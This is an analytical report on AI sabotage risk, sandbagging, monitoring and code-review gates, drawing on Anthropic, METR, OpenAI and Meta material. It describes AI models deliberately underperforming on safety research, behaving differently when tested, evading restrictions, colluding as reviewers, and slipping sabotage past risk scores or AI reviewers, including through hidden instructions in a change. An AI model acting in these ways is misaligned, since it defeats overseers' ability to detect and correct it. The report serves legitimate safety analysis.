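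Mislabelled transcripts resemble poisoned training data. Each wrong label could be an honest error, but the labels don't influence anything until they are combined into a dataset or a count. Suppose an agent labels 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful, and marks 30 of the harmful ones as harmless. If people relabel a random sample of 200 without seeing the agent's labels, they would find about 20 harmful transcripts, including about six that the agent had marked harmless. If honest labellers miss 10% of harmful transcripts, they would miss six or more out of 20 only about 1% of the time.

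This is stronger evidence than a reviewer could get from any one label. It still depends on knowing how often honest labellers make mistakes, and harmful transcripts may be the hardest to label. Having a different model label the same 200 would give a fairer comparison. The organisation could also check whether the wrong labels all favour the same outcome, as with the ten experiments whose errors all made a model look safer.

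If an AI helps a user commit fraud, requiring that user's approval would not stop it, because the user wants the fraud to succeed and would approve each step. A payment that needs a second person's authorisation would still have to pass a gate. Clark and Wilson designed their purchasing rules for this situation.

An agent that coaches a whistleblower is giving advice. It influences what a person decides to say or do, and the person may well be right to do it. No gate could separate harmful from helpful coaching unless someone judged the whole conversation, and an organisation that reviewed such conversations in advance would create an obvious new danger. The grouping holds up reasonably well across the four cases, but it sorts routes to harm better than types of behaviour.

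### The case for low risk without a gate

If sandbagging doesn't pass through any gate that can detect it, an organisation needs another reason to think the risk is low. Anthropic's August 2026 report, which covers Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2, is the fullest attempt to give one.

The report divides the risk from naturally emerging misalignment (misalignment that nobody engineered) into three parts: misalignment that is already known, any unknown misalignment that appears across a broad range of situations, and any unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each part, the expected harm is the probability that the misalignment exists, times the harm it would do if nothing stopped it, times the share of that harm the company fails to prevent. As thezvi points out, this is an accounting identity, so it is true by definition.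 Its usefulness depends on whether anyone can estimate the numbers.

Suppose the probability of misalignment is 5%, the unchecked harm would be 100 units, and safeguards fail to prevent 20% of it. The expected harm is then 1 unit, and a gate that stops half of what the other safeguards miss reduces it to 0.5. If neither monitors nor gates can recognise a kind of sandbagging, nearly all of its harm goes unprevented, and the expected harm stays near 5 units. The company can then reduce it only by making misalignment less likely or by limiting how much damage poor work can do.

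Anthropic treats sandbagging separately here. In Claim 5.1 of its report, it argues that it would probably prevent catastrophic harm from reversible threats "other than diffuse sandbagging" in its internal use of the models. This is the argument from repeated attempts described earlier, with the added step that the company would act in time after detecting one attempt.

Sandbagging fits the beginning of this chain better than any other threat, because it happens constantly and in plain view. The chain breaks at detection, because a monitor may read all 500 of an agent's weak suggestions without recognising any as deliberate. Unlike repeated attempts at weight theft, which give more chances to catch the thief, more mediocre work mainly lowers the company's opinion of what the model can do.

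Claim 5.2 is that the company would probably also prevent catastrophic harm from diffuse sandbagging, because sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own and the company could catch it. The report spends about six pages on Claim 5.1 and less than one on Claim 5.2. Claim 5.3 covers irreversible harms from internal use, and Claim 5.4 covers harms from outside use.

Thezvi accepts that deliberate sandbagging would probably be discovered over time and is unlikely to cause serious problems yet. But thezvi thinks models clearly also underperform to some extent because they lack motivation, and that this is much less likely to be caught. This is a good objection, because a person who finds safety paperwork dull may do it badly without ever deciding to, which leaves no plan for an investigator to find.

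Anthropic expressed a similar worry in its February report. It thought it fairly likely that a model that regularly sandbagged on purpose would mention this in its written reasoning often enough for someone to notice. The remaining risk was mostly in cases where the context made both the reason to sandbag and the best way to do it obvious. The model might then sandbag without reasoning about it at all, which would leave a monitor nothing to read.

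This also limits what we can conclude from the internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic says found no sandbagging. If the monitoring had a 50% chance of detecting any sandbagging that existed, finding none halves the odds that there was any. With a 10% chance of detection, the odds fall by only 10%.

### METR's reviews

Because gates and monitors are both weak, the case for low risk from sandbagging depends mostly on evidence about the models' goals. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments, and its main doubts are about that evidence.

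METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. It then reviewed the separate sabotage report for Opus 4.6, which is nearly identical to the sabotage section of the February report. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

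METR disagreed mainly about how reliably Anthropic's alignment assessment would reveal a misaligned model. The model might recognise that it was being tested and behave better than usual. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It recommended investigating both test recognition and hidden misaligned reasoning more deeply.

METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The lack of incidents is reasonable evidence against weight theft or an attack on the company's systems, which would probably cause one. It is much weaker evidence against sandbagging, since a year of slightly worse safety research would cause no incident. Anthropic acknowledged in April that a misaligned model could in principle act only in ways that would go unnoticed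 for many months. The company considered this very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6, because it would have expected some earlier failures to give a warning.

The review of the August misalignment argument was lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only Anthropic's internal report as evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. A section heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes METR's position as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

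METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This matters because Anthropic assumed frequent human participation when it estimated that sandbagging could at most quadruple the length of a safety project. In February, Anthropic expected that participation to change as it developed more automated agents for safety research, which would make the estimate less reliable.

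### Comparing work with known ability

The most direct way to look for sandbagging is to compare what an agent produces with what it can produce. Research areas differ too much in difficulty to simply compare an agent's work across them, but an organisation could partly avoid this problem by writing two versions of the same task. Success in one version would make AI systems easier to control, while success in the other would only improve a product. For example, an agent might look for the cause of the same bug in a program that counts dangerous answers and in one that counts spelling mistakes.

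Suppose an agent solves 80% of 200 product versions and 65% of 200 safety versions. The difference of 15 percentage points is more than three standard deviations, so chance alone would rarely explain it. An agent that held back less and solved 75% of the safety versions would be much harder to catch, because even a difference of two standard deviations would take about 550 tasks of each type. As with the monthly count of errors, more data would not help if the two versions differed slightly in difficulty.

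Omissions need a slightly different test. A researcher could plant ten flaws in each of several experimental plans and ask the agent to criticise them. If the agent usually finds eight flaws in plans for product experiments but five in plans for safety experiments, the researcher can identify the missing criticisms by checking them against the planted flaws. This method works only for flaws that people already know about, so it can't reveal that an agent is withholding an idea nobody else has had.

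Both tests work only if the agent sometimes tries hard. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that models could sandbag capability evaluations, either on human instructions or by their own choice. A model that could solve 80% of tasks but solves 65% in every test would show no difference between the two versions, and the organisation would conclude that 65% was the model's limit. A model that recognises planted tasks could work well on those and badly on the rest.

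Performance during training may be a better guide to ability. Anthropic trains its models to do well on mathematics and software tasks, and since this training rewards success, sandbagging on similar tasks is unlikely. If a model's ability at potentially risky tasks peaked near the start of the later stages of training and then slowly declined with no innocent explanation, Anthropic would probably investigate whether the model was sandbagging.

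Training could also reduce sandbagging as well as reveal it. In February, Anthropic did not directly train its models to perform well on safety research tasks, though it thought the pressure to do well on coding and machine learning tasks probably carried over to some extent. Adding safety tasks with checkable answers would extend that pressure to safety research. It would help less with choosing research questions or giving advice, where answers are hard to check and a model might learn to impress its graders instead of doing good work.

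Attempts to find sandbagging give some reason for caution about all of these methods. Anthropic once instructed ten older models to behave oddly and tested an automated auditor on them. The auditor identified seven, and one of the three it missed was passively holding back on research in a way that could be confused with ordinary weakness.

Until such tests improve, the surest protection is to avoid depending on a single agent for ideas or judgement. A researcher can write their own list of methods before reading the agent's, and ask a model from another developer for a third list. If the best method appears on only one list, the team still has it and doesn't have to decide whether a model left it out on purpose.

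## What do gates cost in speed and reviewer time?

Gates delay work, take up reviewers' hours, use computing power when the reviewers are automatic, and lead people to stop attempting some work because getting approval is too much trouble. Delay can grow most suddenly, because a small increase in work can make the wait much longer.

### How a queue forms

Suppose one engineer reviews all of a team's pull requests and has eight hours a day to do it. If a review takes 20 minutes on average, the engineer can complete 24 a day. Even if only 19 arrive, a new request will often have to wait behind several others, because requests arrive unevenly and some reviews take much longer than others.

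In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait before a review starts is ρ/(1−ρ) times the average review time, where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time in use. At 80% use, the multiplier is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so if reviews average 20 minutes, the average wait is 80 minutes.

| Reviewer's time in use | Requests per day | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9.6 | 13 minutes |
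| 80% | 19.2 | 80 minutes |
| 90% | 21.6 | 180 minutes |
| 95% | 22.8 | 380 minutes |
| 99% | 23.8 | 33 hours |

The waits are in working time, so 33 hours is about four days. If AI agents double the number of requests from 9.6 to 19.2 a day, the wait grows by just over an hour, and the team may conclude it can handle more. A further increase of only 19% then adds five hours to the wait. At 30 requests a day, the queue grows by six requests a day, so 120 are waiting after 20 working days.

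In the model, requests arrive at random, review times vary a lot, and one person takes the requests in order. If every review took exactly 20 minutes, the waits would be half as long. Waits are also shorter when two reviewers share a queue, at about 36 minutes when both are 80% busy, but they still rise to about 185 minutes when both are 95% busy.

A few very large changes can delay everyone else's. If nine reviews in ten take 10 minutes and the tenth takes 110, the average is still 20 minutes, but the wait for a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time rises from 80 minutes to 130. Extra review rounds also lengthen the wait. Zhong and colleagues found that AI-generated code took 11.8% more rounds than people's code. At that rate, a reviewer who was busy 80% of the time with people's code would be busy 89% of the time with the same number of AI-generated changes, and the wait would roughly double.

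### Review times as AI use rises

The largest sets of measurements come from companies that sell tools to software teams and so have a commercial interest in finding a bottleneck. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers 22,000 developers over about two years. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Between the low-use and high-use quarters, the median time before a first review rose by 156.6% and the median time in review rose by 441.5%.

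The second figure probably overstates the extra work for reviewers because it measures how long tasks stay in review. Faros took these times from systems such as Jira, where teams record each task's stage. A task can stay in review while nobody is reading it or while its author is making corrections, so reviewers may not have spent five times as many hours on the work.

Much smaller increases in work could have caused these delays. The average developer merged 16.2% more pull requests, and the average pull request was 51.3% larger. If review time grows in proportion to size, the reviewing load rises by about 76%. In the simple model, a reviewer who was 50% busy would become 88% busy, and the wait would rise from 20 minutes to more than three and a half hours. The measured delay before a first review grew much less. Perhaps reviewers had more spare time to begin with, or started reading less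 carefully.

Merges without any review rose by 31.3%, but Faros doesn't say what share of merges went unreviewed before the rise. If the figure counts pull requests per developer, part of the rise reflects the larger number of merges, and the unreviewed share grew by about 13%, for example from 10% to 11.3%.

In *Agentic Code Review*, the programmer Osmani (2026) thinks reviewers stopped because they couldn't keep up, not because anyone decided to. That is plausible, but the data don't establish the reason, and some teams may have deliberately stopped reviewing low-risk changes. Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite trend in public projects.

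Three other limits apply to the Faros figures. Faros reported only measures with a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so a measure that hardly moved would not appear. Teams may have changed in other ways over the two years. Agents working on their own opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests, so the figures mostly describe people using AI tools. A company whose agents do most of the work could have longer queues, or could have rebuilt its review process to avoid them.

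As reviews got longer, bugs per pull request rose by 28.7% and incidents per pull request more than tripled. The reviews may still have helped, since the larger changes might have caused even more trouble without them. But a change that spends longer in review has not necessarily been reviewed more carefully.

CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) gives a less direct measure. CircleCI runs automated tests on new code, and the report covers more than 28 million test runs from September 2025. For the median team, runs on feature branches (copies of the code where developers work on changes) rose by 15% in a year, while runs on the main branch fell by 7%. In an update for the second quarter of 2026, CircleCI found that runs on feature branches had grown by 7.7% in a year, while runs on the main branch had not grown.

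A review queue could produce this pattern, but so could failing tests. In September 2025, 29% of test runs on the main branch failed. Activity on feature branches can also rise because the same change takes more attempts. The update attributes "massive review backlogs" to large merge requests but includes no measurement of any backlog.

In the CircleCI report, activity across all branches grew by an average of 59%, but most of that growth came from the busiest teams, and the median team's total activity grew by only 4%. Some accounts make these figures sound more dramatic. Codacy's *AI Is Breaking Code Review*, for example, says at one point that feature-branch activity rose by 59%.

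Data from LinearB, another seller of engineering tools, suggest that reviewers put off looking at agents' work. The sample covers 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 organisations in 2025, according to baeseokjae's *LinearB 2026 Engineering Benchmarks*. Codacy reports that agents' pull requests waited 5.3 times as long for a reviewer as those written without AI. It infers that reviewers need more time to evaluate agents' pull requests, but the wait ends when the review begins, so it doesn't include evaluation time.

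A more likely explanation is that reviewers choose other work first. This may be reasonable, since AI-assisted pull requests merge at less than half the rate of those written by people (Lines, *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code*).

In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey describe an analysis of 1,110 comments that Google engineers wrote in the third quarter of 2025. Many engineers saved time writing code but spent it checking what the AI had written. Part of the burden also moved from the author to the reviewer, because an author can generate a huge change quickly but the reviewer still has to check it line by line. The comments only describe what engineers noticed, so we can't use them to measure how many hours moved.

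Writing code faster can also speed up the whole process only so much. DX (2026) reports that Microsoft engineers spend only about 14% of their time writing code. If AI reduced that time to zero and nothing else changed, the same work would still take 86% as long. If reviews and other checks then grew by a sixth, they would cancel the saving.

### Does outside approval prevent failures?

The best-known evidence against approval gates comes from DORA, a research programme on software delivery that is now part of Google. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, which draws on its 2019 survey report, says that organisations that required approval from a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee outside the team) delivered software more slowly. DORA found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with a lower change failure rate, the share of changes that cause a failure.

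Earlier surveys had similar results. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, analysed data from 2014 to 2017 and found that outside approval was associated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures. Outside approval had no correlation with the change failure rate, as quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

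DORA suggests that outside approval can make changes riskier by making them larger. If a board meets every two weeks, a change finished at a random time waits a week on average, even if the board needs only five minutes to discuss it. Teams respond by releasing many changes together, which makes the faulty one harder to find when a release fails.

A review by the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks in Britain, supports this argument. It found that firms making smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates than those with longer release cycles, according to a passage quoted by Kosli. The firms with more frequent releases may also have had better engineers or newer systems, which could explain part of the difference.

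Outside approval could still prevent some failures even though it isn't correlated with fewer of them. Octopus Deploy notes that companies sometimes create a board after a series of failed releases. Such a company could still have more failures than average even if its board prevents some, which would hide the board's benefit in a survey.

The same Financial Conduct Authority review, which covered about a million changes, found that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they examined, and that some boards rejected no changes in 2019. A board that approves everything may still reduce risk, because engineers may prepare a change more carefully when they know a board will examine it. sysdesign-wiki therefore goes a little too far in concluding that such a board can't be filtering out risk. But if a board has never rejected a change, there is no evidence that it would recognise a bad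 one.

DORA still recommends an ordinary merge gate, where a colleague reviews the change and the approval is recorded in the team's development system. It objects to distant approvers who may not understand a change, and to sending every change through the same process. Forrester's *The New Change Management* similarly reports that effective change management is associated with better availability (the share of time a service is working), but that sending all changes to a board is not.

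A rule that a senior engineer must approve every AI-assisted change avoids the first problem but not the second. If 16 engineers each submit three such changes a day and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take 16 hours a day. Four senior engineers with two hours each to spare could do half of them. DORA warns that companies often respond to failures by adding approvals, which cause longer delays and larger releases.

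This research also measured failures that somebody noticed and had to repair. An undercount of dangerous answers causes no outage, so it would not raise the change failure rate, and catching it would not lower the rate. The surveys are good evidence that badly placed approvals slow teams down, but they provide little evidence about whether approvals stop sabotage.

### Reviewer hours at Anthropic

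In February 2026, the supervisor that read the work of Anthropic's coding agent after the fact produced about 10,000 alerts a week. A second model discarded common false alarms, and an automatic tool summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, according to Anthropic.

If a transcript takes 15 minutes to read, 20 take five hours. Reading all 10,000 alerts would take 2,500 hours a week, full-time work for more than 60 people. The automatic steps save almost all of this time, but they could discard a real case of sabotage. Anthropic had tested the supervisor, which caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks, but had not tested the model that discards alerts.

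These alerts took up reviewer time but did not make any agent wait. If each alert had instead stopped an action until a person decided whether to allow it, the agents would have been interrupted 10,000 times a week. Even at five minutes per decision, reviewing them would have taken more than 800 hours a week.

The effect of such a wait depends on who is waiting. An agent can move on to another task if it has one, and it uses little computing power while paused. A person supervising several agents has to remember where each one stopped. Faros found that developers with high AI use worked on 67.4% more pull requests per day, so they were probably switching between tasks more often.

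### Computing power and paused training at OpenAI

Automatic review uses computing power instead of reviewers' time. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. If the company has a fixed supply of chips for both, it can run only about 83% as much model activity as it could without monitoring. OpenAI will not charge customers for the extra computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

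The cost varies a lot with the kind of work. According to a later article in NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the system first screens most activity with cheap detectors. A larger AI reviewer then examines whatever they flag, plus a random 5% of the rest. But the most advanced training runs and OpenAI's internal coding agents skip the cheap screening, and the larger reviewer checks them at the end of every turn. Monitoring this riskier work probably costs more than average.

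This 20% comes from monitoring, most of which happens while the work continues. A gate that ran the same checks could use a similar amount of computing power, but the agent would also have to wait for the result.

Delays to training have been much more visible. After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scored attempts) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. In mid-August, its largest planned run was still on hold. Many other jobs involving Astra, its most capable model at the time, were also paused until they met new security requirements. OpenAI said meeting these requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

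The pause also delayed Astra's release to customers by some weeks, Fortune (2026) reported. According to IT之家, OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its strongest models for another 11 days from 20 September, after a model in training got past its internet restrictions. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements, including safety cases, slow releases.

These pauses are a poor estimate of the delay a working gate would cause. OpenAI had to stop a lot of work at once to repair its defences after incidents. Routine approvals would cause shorter, more predictable delays. If approving a large training run took one day and the company started ten such runs in a year, the approvals would cause ten days of delay in total, one for each run.

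A gate that refuses everything when it fails, as OpenAI's Control Room does, can also stop work that nobody objects to. Even if such a gate were available 99.9% of the time, all the research that depends on it would stop for almost nine hours a year. Letting requests through during a failure would avoid these delays, but an agent that could make the gate fail could then bypass it.

Approval gates can also slow safety research. A process that turned a two-day safety experiment into an eight-day one would cause the same fourfold delay that Anthropic feared from sandbagging, even with no saboteur. OpenAI seems to have recognised this problem, as it moved safety and alignment jobs to its new environments first so they could restart before other work.

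### Fewer interruptions, more pull requests

Anthropic reports that, among business customers who have adopted auto mode, people using it ship about 25% more pull requests. This gives some indication of what organisations gain by removing the wait for approval. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, auto mode's classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May, whereas a user approving commands by hand might face dozens of prompts.

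The 25% is a correlation. Anthropic did not assign users to auto mode at random, and people who choose it may already give agents more work or have tasks that suit long, uninterrupted sessions. A fair test would give auto mode to a random half of the teams that want it and compare the two halves.

The number of pull requests can also rise faster than the amount of useful work. Osmani cites figures from GitClear, a company that analyses code, in which daily AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users but were only about 12% more productive than they had been a year earlier. These figures use different baselines, so they don't show that most of the extra code was worthless.

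Even if auto mode causes the whole increase, some of the waiting may move to the merge gate. A reviewer who was already 80% busy would have no spare time after a 25% rise in requests, and the queue would keep growing. To find out whether removing a prompt saved time, a company should measure how long tasks take from the first instruction to running software.

### Work that nobody attempts

Finally, gates can discourage people from making requests at all. If getting approval takes an hour of a developer's time, the developer will probably not bother with a fix that would save half an hour. This effect is the hardest to measure because a gate's log shows how long each request waited and what the reviewer decided, but not the requests that people never made.

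Suppose a company starts requiring sign-off with a two-day wait, and the number of small experiments its researchers run drops from 100 a month to 60. The log would record 60 two-day waits, but not the 40 experiments that were never run. If one experiment in 20 leads to something useful, the company also loses two useful results a month. Some of the 40 would probably have been a waste of time, so the sign-off could also have a small benefit that is equally hard to see.

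A company could estimate the loss by introducing the sign-off in some teams a few months before others, then comparing how many small experiments each group runs. It could also ask researchers to note ideas they dropped because of the wait, though they will forget many of them. If the number of small changes suddenly fell and the average change grew larger, that would be another sign of this loss.

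People may also do the work without asking for approval. Many Claude Code users already avoid permission prompts by writing broad rules or turning the checks off. Researchers who face a slow sign-off can also run an experiment informally and act on the result without recording it. The company then still spends time on the gate, but the gate doesn't cover the work that people found too urgent to delay.

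Small safety checks are especially easy to drop, because the researcher often expects them to find nothing. In the running example, a researcher might wonder whether very long answers are more dangerous than short ones. An agent could test this in an hour using the stored answers. If the test needs a two-day sign-off and the release report is due tomorrow, the researcher will probably leave it out, and the program will go on skipping the long answers.

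## How can the review load be reduced without weakening the gate?

A company with more changes than its reviewers can read has to decide which ones a person will review. It can sort changes by risk, let AI systems review some of them, or have people read a random sample. All of these save time, but some would be much easier for a saboteur to get around than others.

### Holding the riskiest changes

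Meta gives every pull request, which it calls a "diff", a diff risk score that estimates how likely the change is to cause a serious incident. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of the score. The simpler one uses a formula that weighs facts about a change, such as how many files it touches, whether those files have caused incidents before and how experienced its author is. The other uses a language model that reads the title, the test plan and the code.

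Both versions learn from past incidents. When a serious fault reaches users, Meta's experts identify the change that triggered it, so the company has an unusually reliable record of harmful changes. Abreu and colleagues trained the language model on part of this record and tested it on 181,052 later changes, 305 of which had caused incidents.

Meta first used the score to relax its code freezes, which had blocked nearly all changes during periods such as holidays. With the score, it can hold only the riskiest changes. Anyone whose change is held can wait for the freeze to end, rework the change to lower its score, or ask for an exception. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) compared scoring with an older method, in which experts listed the parts of the code where they thought changes were most dangerous.

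| Changes held | How Meta would have chosen them | Incidents caught | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Language model | 26.2% | Abreu and colleagues |
| 10% | Language model | 42.3% | Abreu and colleagues |
| 27.3% | Experts' list | 38% | Mockus and colleagues |
| 27.3% | Formula | 60.8% | Mockus and colleagues |
| 50% | Language model | 88.5% | Abreu and colleagues |

These figures suggest that holding 20% of changes would catch about half of the incidents, and holding 30% would catch a little over 60%. Both estimates are rough because the two papers tested different models on different changes.

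The score is useful even though nearly all the changes it flags are harmless. In the 2024 test, Meta would have had to hold about 18,000 changes to catch 129 of the 305 harmful ones, so about one in 140 held changes would have been harmful. Holding 18,000 changes at random would have caught about 30 of the harmful ones.

Meta has also used the score in practice, holding 16% of changes during one winter holiday period and letting some of those through when their authors gave a reason. Engineers merged 42% more changes than in the previous winter's freeze, yet incidents fell by 52%. Meta may have improved other things between the two winters, so the score may not explain the whole drop in incidents.

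Meta (2025) counted 19 uses for its risk tools by August 2025, including choosing reviewers and deciding which tests to run. *DRS-OSS* (2025) is a similar tool that is free and runs on one 20-gigabyte graphics processor. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a classifier for Amazon's Prime Video, where about 5% of changes put into production lead to an incident, compared with 0.17% in Meta's test. Because incidents are more common at Prime Video, a warning there would be much more likely to be right than one from an equally accurate tool at Meta.

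A score can also reduce how much of each change a person reads. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, highlighted the two blocks of code that most influenced the model's attention when it scored a change. These blocks made up 26% of the changed lines on average, and in 54% of cases they covered the lines that experts blamed for an outage. The highlights are a good place to start, but a reviewer who read nothing else would miss the cause almost half the time.

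It is less clear how much the extra attention achieves. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues) reports a randomised trial on 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. For half of them, an additional reviewer was assigned and the author was warned. Reviewers of those changes made 6% more comments, and authors abandoned 13% more of the changes. But reviewers' active reading time rose by only about 1%, and the trial did not measure whether fewer incidents followed.

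### Why a score trained on accidents can miss sabotage

A high score means that a change resembles earlier ones that caused incidents, but sabotage need not resemble them. In the running example, the change that skips long answers alters a few lines in one research program, and no customer would notice if the program gave a wrong count. If Meta's experts had never recorded such an incident, every change like this would appear in the training data as harmless. The agent's long record of merged changes might lower the score further, because the formula assigns lower risk to experienced contributors.

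If a sabotaged change is no more likely than any other to get a high risk score, holding the highest-scoring 10% of changes for review catches 10% of the sabotage, the same as choosing at random. If the saboteur keeps its changes small and avoids files with a bad history, choosing by score would catch less than choosing at random.

Liu and colleagues' highlighter gives a score of zero to any code in a file it classifies as a test, because tests rarely cause outages. Reviewers who relied on the highlights could therefore miss an agent's removal of a test.

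An organisation can fill some of these gaps by listing its most important code and having a person review every change to that code, whatever the score. It can then use the score to sort all other changes. The list might include the program that counts dangerous answers, the tests that protect it, the access rules and the software that runs the gates. Meta's experts were worse than the formula at predicting incidents, but people can list code because of the harm it could do, even if it has never done any.

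### Merging without a human reviewer at Meta

In the public projects that Duma and colleagues studied, AI agents were often the only recorded reviewers. Meta also lets some changes merge with no human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that uses the risk score to find the safest changes instead of the riskiest. Meta built it after the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and the share reviewed within 24 hours fell.

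Many of the AI-written changes come from standard instructions, each written for one type of task, such as removing unused code. RADAR first checks that the task has caused no incidents in the past 60 days and that engineers have seldom reversed or rejected its changes. It then checks the risk score, and a language model reads the code and sorts each part of the change into safe or risky categories. The model approves the change only if it classifies every part as safe, with confidence of at least 8 out of 10. An approved change merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

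RADAR reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000 of them. The merged changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often as other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. This is good evidence that Meta can identify changes that are unlikely to cause incidents, but weak evidence about the AI reviewer, because changes chosen for low risk would have caused few incidents even if nobody had read them.

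The time savings are also hard to interpret. Adams and colleagues report that the median time to finish a change fell by "over 330%", but a length of time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that changes reviewed by people took several times as long. The median time for review, including the wait for it to start, fell by a more believable 35%.

By default, a person's change qualifies for RADAR only if it is among the 5% with the lowest risk. For most AI systems the limit is 20%, and for tasks with a good record it is 50%. The higher limits make sense for preventing accidents, because the AI systems do narrower tasks. They are backwards as a defence against sabotage, because they let the AI systems, whose goals are in doubt, get more of their changes through without anyone reading them.

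The categories could also let sabotage through. RADAR's reviewer counts "defensive programming additions", code that keeps a program running when it gets unexpected input, as safe. A change that skips very long answers to prevent a crash could easily pass for one, although the reviewer is also supposed to check for logic errors.

### A million pull requests

The largest study of AI reviewers found faster decisions but no improvement in review quality. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 public projects between May 2022 and February 2026. It divided each project's history into three periods: before the project used generative AI for review, after a language model first commented on a change, and after an AI agent first reviewed one. An agent can look up other parts of the project and run tools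 before it comments.

The time to a decision fell in two of the three groups of projects. In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, it fell from 8.5 days per thousand lines of code to 6.0 once agents were reviewing. In those that made little use of language models but adopted agents quickly, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9. It did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on the earlier language models.

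Dividing review time by the number of lines makes reviews of large changes look faster. If a 1,000-line change and a 500-line change both wait two days, the larger one counts as twice as fast, and in the two groups that sped up, agents were more often involved in large changes. But some of the improvement is probably real, because in the same two groups, reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents were less likely to take more than two days, regardless of the size of the change.

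Zhong and colleagues measured quality by six warning signs in the review process, not by the number of bugs. The signs included a missing description, a change of more than 500 lines, and no reviewer other than the author. Between 69% and 76% of pull requests reviewed only by people had at least one warning sign, compared with 78% to 94% of those with AI reviewers.

Most of that difference came from one sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI reviewer that a project runs on every change triggers this sign automatically, so the sign is little evidence of how many bugs the reviewer misses. Relying on one reviewer is still a reasonable concern for sabotage, because an agent that finds a weakness in that reviewer can use it on every change the reviewer sees.

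The study also found that when agents started the review or several agents took part, they usually posted a summary of the change and a person then replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the change was merged. A project may count this as a review by both an agent and a person, but if the person relied on the agent's summary, their review adds little protection.

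### The argument for ending human code review

The software researcher Monperrus argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes, and gives three reasons. First, agents can do everything reviewers are supposed to do, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge of the code. Second, having agents write code and people review it won't work, because people can't keep up and start approving whatever looks plausible. Third, developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, which is a poor use of their time if agents find most of the same problems.

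Monperrus would still have people approve high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a named person to be responsible. The agents could approve everything else on their own.

The second part is the most convincing. People refused far fewer dangerous commands than the auto mode classifier did, and reviewers with a full queue have good reason to skim. But showing that human review is often poor does not show that agent review is good. Monperrus offers no new experiment. He proposes that future research settle the question by having people and agents look for the same known defects. He acknowledges that until someone does this on a broad set of defects, claims that either is better "rest on proxy evidence".

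The argument also treats a change's author as a source of mistakes. If the author might be a saboteur, the reviewer has to be independent as well as competent. Monperrus recognises part of this problem, noting that models from the same family may share blind spots and that text hidden in a change could instruct an AI reviewer to approve it. His main answer to missed defects is to require agreement between several agents, preferably built on different models.

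### When the reviewer is related to the author

Different models are better than copies of one model, but they may still make similar errors, as the studies of correlated mistakes found. An AI reviewer may also prefer work like its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

Collusion would be worse, because the reviewer would recognise the sabotage and approve it anyway. Two copies of a model with the same hidden goal might be able to do this without exchanging messages, as long as the reviewer worked out what the change was for.

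In February 2026, Anthropic gave limited opportunity for collusion as one reason for thinking that Claude Opus 4.6 could not undermine the assessment of its alignment. That reason would be weaker at a merge gate where Claude models review one another's code all day.

An organisation could test an AI reviewer for favouritism by giving it the same faulty changes under different labels. If, for example, it approves 15% of them when told that a person wrote them and 30% when told that its own model did, the label must account for the difference. If the label makes no difference but the reviewer misses more faults in changes that its own model wrote, it may share the author's blind spots or recognise the author's style. For that comparison, testers would need to match the faults in its own model's changes with equally difficult faults in changes by other authors.

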